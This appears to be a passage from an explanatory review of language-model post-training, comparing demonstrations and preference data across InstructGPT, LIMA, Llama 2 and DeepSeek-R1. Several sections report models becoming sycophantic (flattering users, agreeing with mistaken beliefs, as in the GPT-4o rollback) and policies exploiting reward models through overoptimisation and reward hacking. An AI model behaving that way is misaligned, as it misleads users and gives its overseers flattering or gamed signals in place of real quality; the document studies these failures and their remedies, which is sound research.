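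Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers received the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As the theory predicted, best-of-N sampling made answers more sycophantic on those questions as N grew, and less sycophantic on the rest. A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than its SFT version. The questions came from benchmarks, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary conversations.

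### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

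Before the release, the model scored well on OpenAI's own evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead based on the users' response. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

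OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment, and it didn't publish an experiment that removed only the new reward. Still, the explanation fits Shapira and colleagues' mechanism. They also conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because that person may hold the mistaken belief. In ChatGPT, the people who write the prompts also give the thumbs ratings. The trial with users had a similar weakness, since it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward measured.

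### Fresh labels

If the reward model fails on new text, fresh comparisons of that text can correct it, as in the Atari experiments. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that repeated rounds of labelling, reward modelling and RL are effective but slow and expensive. Gao and colleagues' RL curve gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, and α and β don't change, the final gold score is βd log k higher than with one round, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount.

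In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of the method, using a gold model to supply the labels. Overoptimisation shrank over the rounds, but most versions gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training the reward model on the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones. The pooled dataset was also up to four times as large, so part of its advantage may come from its size rather than from keeping older examples.

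Wolf and colleagues found it safest to restart the policy from the SFT model in each round. A policy that had already learned to exploit one reward model often failed to recover when trained against the next. Their policy had only 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger models. Fresh labels can't correct sycophancy if the raters still prefer answers that agree with them.

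### Ensembles and KL penalties

A cheaper remedy is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and trust a score only when their scores agree, for example by using the lowest one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that this method eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-N sampling, but with PPO it did so only when combined with a suitable KL penalty.

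Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models beat single ones, especially when the members had been both pretrained and fine-tuned separately. But the policy still produced answers that every member overrated. An ensemble can expose an error only if its members disagree about it, and models that learn from the same biased labels tend to share the bias.

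The evidence for KL penalties is weaker than their popularity suggests. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy from going too far, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was no higher than without it. Choosing when to stop is still difficult because the peak in the gold score can't be identified from the proxy score. Raychev and colleagues got better results with weaker regularisation. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating of their stories from 357 to 1,122, though those runs lasted only about 260 steps and longer ones might have passed their peak.

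A small divergence can also be harmful. If the hospital chatbot goes from agreeing with mistaken patients 30% of the time to always agreeing, and the relative probabilities of its agreeing answers don't change, the KL divergence on those prompts is only 1.20. Best-of-16 sampling, which developers regard as gentle, has a divergence of 1.84. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward whenever the user is wrong. They prove that a penalty of the right size prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the trained policy as little as possible. They didn't test it in training, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling. The penalty depends on a program that recognises agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit that program's errors too.

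### The matching weakness of imitation

SFT gives the policy no score to exploit. If the trainers' own answers go along with a mistaken patient 30% of the time, a policy that copies them will do so about 30% of the time, and better copying will only bring it closer to that figure. But SFT can't improve on the trainers. Preference training can, because it can amplify a slight preference among raters, whether that preference is for the truth or reflects a bias. Suppose the raters recognise this fault in the trainers' answers and 60% of them prefer the correction. At β = 0.1, preference training would then cut agreement with the mistaken patient from 30% to 0.7%.

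Good demonstrations also limit the effect of a bad reward. If the SFT policy agrees with mistaken patients only once in 1,000 times, training on the preferences of raters who favour agreement by 60% to 40% raises that rate to about 5%, rather than 96%. This protection depends on where the demonstrations come from. When developers fine-tune a policy on the answers that a reward model scored highest, the policy learns only by imitation, but the answers it imitates already reflect the reward model's errors.

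## What developers report about the models they release

Developers' technical reports cover larger models and datasets than most experiments, and they show how companies divide their effort when a product depends on the results. Four of them give enough figures to compare. Ouyang and colleagues describe OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describe chat models from Meta. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model and an experimental version of it, R1-Zero.

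| Model | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 12,725 | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers to each of 33,207 prompts | 31,144 prompts |
| LIMA | 1,000 | None | None |
| Llama 2-Chat | 27,540, after a start on public data | 1,418,091 collected by Meta | Five successive versions |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Thousands at first, then 804,745, mostly model-written | 66,000, with an AI model as judge | Over 80,000 checkable problems and 66,000 general questions |

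The number of demonstrations can be a misleading measure of how much text a model had to copy. The median answer from InstructGPT's contractors was 18 tokens (words or pieces of words), while many of LIMA's answers run to hundreds. Based on the average lengths in the two reports, LIMA's 1,000 answers contain slightly more text than InstructGPT's 12,725. R1's larger set of demonstrations averages more than 5,000 tokens per example.

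### InstructGPT and the meaning of overfitting

OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned only to predict text, so this result shows the value of training on human data in general. A comparison with an SFT model of equal size is better evidence about preference training. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat that model 73% of the time, but it had also learned from rankings that the SFT model never trained on.

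More demonstrations didn't always help. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. The FLAN model won only 30% of comparisons against the SFT model, which was trained on 13,000 demonstrations, and the T0 model won 27%. The public tasks were mostly ones that a program can grade, such as classification, while OpenAI's customers mainly wanted open-ended writing and ideas.

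The SFT models were trained for 16 passes through their demonstrations. Judging by validation loss, they began to overfit after the first pass, yet further passes improved both their scores from the reward model and their ratings from people. This can happen because validation loss depends on the probability a model gives to the exact words of held-out demonstrations. Suppose half of the held-out hospital summaries say "10 March" and half say "the 10th of March". If more training moves the model's probabilities for these wordings from 70% and 30% to 98% and 2%, its average loss on that phrase rises from 0.78 to 1.97. Patients would accept either wording, so their ratings needn't fall, and can rise if the model has also become better at deciding what to include.

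Zhou and colleagues saw the same mismatch in LIMA. Perplexity, another way of expressing the loss, didn't track the quality of the answers, so they chose among versions from the fifth to the tenth pass through the training data by reading answers to 50 held-out prompts. A rising validation loss therefore doesn't establish that the model's answers have become worse for users. But a model with good ratings may still be overfitted in some ways. OpenAI's test prompts came from new customers, but their requests were broadly similar to those in training, and a model that is overconfident about wording may give less varied answers.

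For InstructGPT, OpenAI chose the final supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model by its score from the reward model, so human rankings influenced even the baseline trained only on demonstrations.

The reward model generalised fairly well to new labellers. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of labellers and tested them on a fifth, the models predicted the fifth group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the training groups. InstructGPT could also follow some instructions in French and answer questions about code, although over 96% of its training data was in English and little of it involved code. The evidence for these abilities is weaker because the team picked the example prompts by hand and didn't measure how often the model succeeded.

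### A thousand demonstrations or a million comparisons

LIMA tested how well a pretrained model could perform after fine-tuning on demonstrations alone. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 750 answers from online communities, 200 that they wrote themselves and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They looked for varied questions and gave the answers a consistent style. They hypothesised that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, so later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

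On 300 new prompts, crowd workers rated LIMA's answer as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time and preferred GPT-4's the other 57%. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 58% of the time against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The models also differed in size, pretraining and much else.

LIMA's comparison with Alpaca is better controlled because both models started from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 machine-generated demonstrations, but people tended to prefer LIMA's answers. In smaller experiments, varied questions and carefully filtered answers improved the results, but adding more examples of the same kind helped little.

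Zhou and colleagues also graded LIMA on 20 prompts unlike its training examples. It failed on four of them (20%), compared with 12% of a general sample of 50 prompts, and gave excellent answers to 45%, compared with 50% in the general sample. This is evidence that a policy trained on a thousand demonstrations can generalise beyond them, but with only 20 prompts, the test could easily have missed a moderate generalisation gap.

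For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues set aside millions of public examples and got notably better results from several thousand good demonstrations, so they stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. When they checked 180 examples, they found that the SFT model's answers were often as good as those written by people, so they moved their annotation effort to comparisons between model answers.

Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and recorded how much better the chosen answer was. Meta collected these comparisons in weekly batches and used them to train new reward models, then new policies. As in the Atari experiments, fresh comparisons kept the reward model accurate as the policy changed. After a million comparisons, more data still improved the reward models. Training on the same comparisons more than once made them overfit, so repetition was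 riskier for them than for InstructGPT's SFT models.

Many of the Llama 2 developers at first preferred demonstrations to comparisons because each demonstration carries more information. Touvron and colleagues concluded that RLHF was highly effective, "particularly given its cost and time effectiveness". They argue that a model trained on many people's writing also copies their worst answers, and that it can't write better than the best of them. Comparisons can get past that limit because people can recognise better answers than they could write themselves. However, the paper doesn't compare RLHF with training on demonstrations that took the same number of hours to produce.

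Meta also used a good deal of imitation in training Llama 2. For the first several versions, it fine-tuned the largest model on that model's own highest-scoring answers, and it added PPO only later. It trained the smaller models on the largest model's selected answers.

The two reports conflict less than they seem to. Both teams found that a small set of good demonstrations worked better than a large, mixed one. Zhou and colleagues did no preference training and compared their model with other companies' models, whereas Meta's Llama 2 team used preference training to improve on its own SFT model. LIMA's results don't show how much preference training would have improved the model.

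### Copying a stronger model

The case for LIMA relied heavily on crowd workers' ratings, which can mislead. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, most of which came from conversations that users had posted online. On 255 new prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's.

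On tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, however, the imitation models scored no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes worse, even with more training data. They had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explained a technical point with an overview, a list and a summary, but the imitation model's list was entirely wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could miss such errors.

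Copying did work for a narrow task. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on about 6,000 factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, its accuracy on questions of that kind rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's. They also found that starting with a larger model helped much more than further imitation.

This result doesn't apply to every attempt to copy a stronger model. Ren and colleagues later improved models' coding and science performance by training them on copied maths solutions, but they started with more capable models and used long solutions that showed the reasoning. ChatGPT's posted answers mostly gave only conclusions, and a model that lacks the underlying knowledge can reproduce only the form of those answers.

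### DeepSeek-R1 and the return of demonstrations

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL, using GRPO, straight after pretraining. It skipped fine-tuning on demonstrations because it suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried. A program rewarded correct answers and the required format. The model generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps, and its score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

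R1-Zero had no SFT stage, but it had already learned by imitation during pretraining, so it could produce plausible attempts for RL to reinforce. Its pretraining data contained a great deal of maths and code, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released version, R1, DeepSeek therefore brought back a small SFT stage. It collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions. People rewrote some in a more natural style, a language model used these as a guide for rewriting others, and people checked the results. R1 then went through RL on reasoning problems, a much larger SFT stage and a final round of RL. The table gives scores in per cent, with R1-Zero for comparison.

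| Test | R1-Zero | Small SFT stage | Reasoning RL | Large SFT stage | Final RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Code editing (Aider-Polyglot) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

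The small SFT stage started from the pretrained model and raised its maths score from 15.6% to 59.0%, though the lower figure may understate the pretrained model's ability if it hadn't learned the answer format. A few thousand examples therefore produced about 70% of R1-Zero's improvement in maths, but those examples came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Human-style demonstrations also improved instruction following and chat. R1's science score stayed below R1-Zero's.

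The large SFT stage included about 600,000 reasoning examples. To produce them, DeepSeek sampled several answers per prompt from the model after its first RL stage and kept the correct ones. The other 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and software engineering. Training the model to imitate this data improved code editing by 19 points, which the company attributes partly to the new software examples.

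No program could check answers for general helpfulness, so DeepSeek used a reward model trained on 66,000 comparisons made by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers four times, in randomised order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek also balanced the lengths of the answers so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to favour long ones.

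The final RL stage used this reward for only the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training could lead to reward hacking. The stage's largest gains were in chat, where R1's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 75.6% to 92.3%. But the AI judge used the benchmark's instructions, so some of that gain may reflect a closer match to the benchmark's criteria rather than to what users want.

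DeepSeek also released smaller models trained to imitate R1's answers. It found that this distillation worked better for a small model than applying large-scale RL to it directly. A small model trained with RL alone has to discover good solutions itself, while one trained on R1's answers learns from solutions that a far larger model has already found. The finding supports imitation as an efficient way to pass on an ability that another model has already acquired.

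### Training mixtures since R1

The distinction between demonstrations and preference data was already becoming less clear before R1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new human preferences and new SFT data, including answers from the latest models. Annotators chose the better of two answers and could then edit it. Meta ranked the edited version above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one, so one annotation could supply both an improved answer and two comparisons.

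Reports from 2026 describe several mixtures of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT followed by a short RL stage. The developer had spent most of its computing time on pretraining and calls the result a preliminary release. The SFT demonstrations include recordings of whole coding sessions, with edits, tool use and test results, so that the model learns to test and revise programs as well as write them.

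DeepSeek trained specialist models for its next generation, each by SFT and then RL. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company then replaced the mixed RL stage that had completed earlier models with on-policy distillation, in which teacher models score the final model's own answers. DeepSeek also added recordings of AI agents at work to the training data before post-training began, so even the "pretrained" model had been trained on demonstrations of such tasks.

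Models now write many of the demonstrations too, including the millions that the Think version of Olmo 3 was trained to imitate. When demonstrations are this plentiful, their quality and variety are a bigger concern than their number.

Human comparisons are harder to trace. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, reports that many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models to avoid collecting human preferences. He says the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. He also says that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected the data. People still write prompts and work on tasks that are difficult for the best models.

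AI feedback makes comparisons cheap to collect, but the reward model then learns to predict an AI's judgements rather than people's. R1's helpfulness reward model, for example, was trained to predict DeepSeek-V3's judgements, so it could inherit any mistaken preferences in that model. RLHF in the strict sense, where people make the comparisons, is therefore only one of the methods that developers now call preference training.

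### The human cost of each kind of data

Available prices are usually for whole contracts rather than single items. Lambert puts a smaller order of preference data at about $500,000 and says a typical contract lasts six weeks. Readers can roughly compare human time using the numbers in the reports.

Meta collected 51 comparisons for every demonstration when training Llama 2. The comparisons therefore took more work in total, unless each demonstration took more than 51 times as long as a comparison. The answers being compared averaged 234 tokens, or about 175 words. If annotators read 240 words a minute and write 20, and the demonstrations were about as long as these answers, reading two answers would take a minute and a half, and writing a demonstration would take nine minutes. On those assumptions, the comparisons would have taken about 35,000 hours and the demonstrations about 4,000.

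For InstructGPT's contractors, making one ranking could easily take longer than writing one demonstration. A demonstration was often only a sentence, but a ranking required them to read and rate several answers. Each ranking did produce many pairwise comparisons, though.

Many comparisons also carry little information. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 81% of pairs where one answer was significantly better, but on only 55% of pairs where the difference was negligible. Teams have to collect comparisons while training is under way. Lambert notes that they often have to throw out more data from the first batches, and that human-written demonstrations involve less time pressure. But good demonstrations need skilled writers, and Zhou and colleagues found even their small set laborious to write.

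For the largest InstructGPT model, reinforcement learning used about 12 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning, but the two together used less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. R1's reinforcement learning stage used a larger share, roughly 5% of pretraining compute.

### Why success doesn't identify the cause

Developers usually change several things between one version of a model and the next. Each new version of Llama 2 could differ from the last in its comparisons, reward model, prompts and learning algorithm. R1's stages are unusually well documented, but the large SFT stage added new subjects as well as more imitation, and the final RL stage combined several rewards. The scores show that the stage as a whole helped, but not how much each part contributed.

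The order of the stages also matters. RL after good SFT starts from a policy that already succeeds fairly often, so the gain from RL depends on the demonstrations. To find out what each stage contributed, a developer would have to retrain the same model with each stage removed in turn and its human effort moved elsewhere, which few can afford to do at full scale.

Published recipes are also a selected sample. If ten teams tried a method and only the two that succeeded published it, readers would see no failures. Touvron and colleagues mention one setback. The third version of Llama 2 became worse at writing rhymes after training only on answers from the version before it. They fixed the problem by adding the best answers from earlier versions, but give no figures. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that is never used for a final model.

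Outside researchers can study the effects of training more closely when a developer releases the model from every stage. Karouzos and colleagues used such releases of Olmo 3 to trace how its outputs lost variety at each stage.
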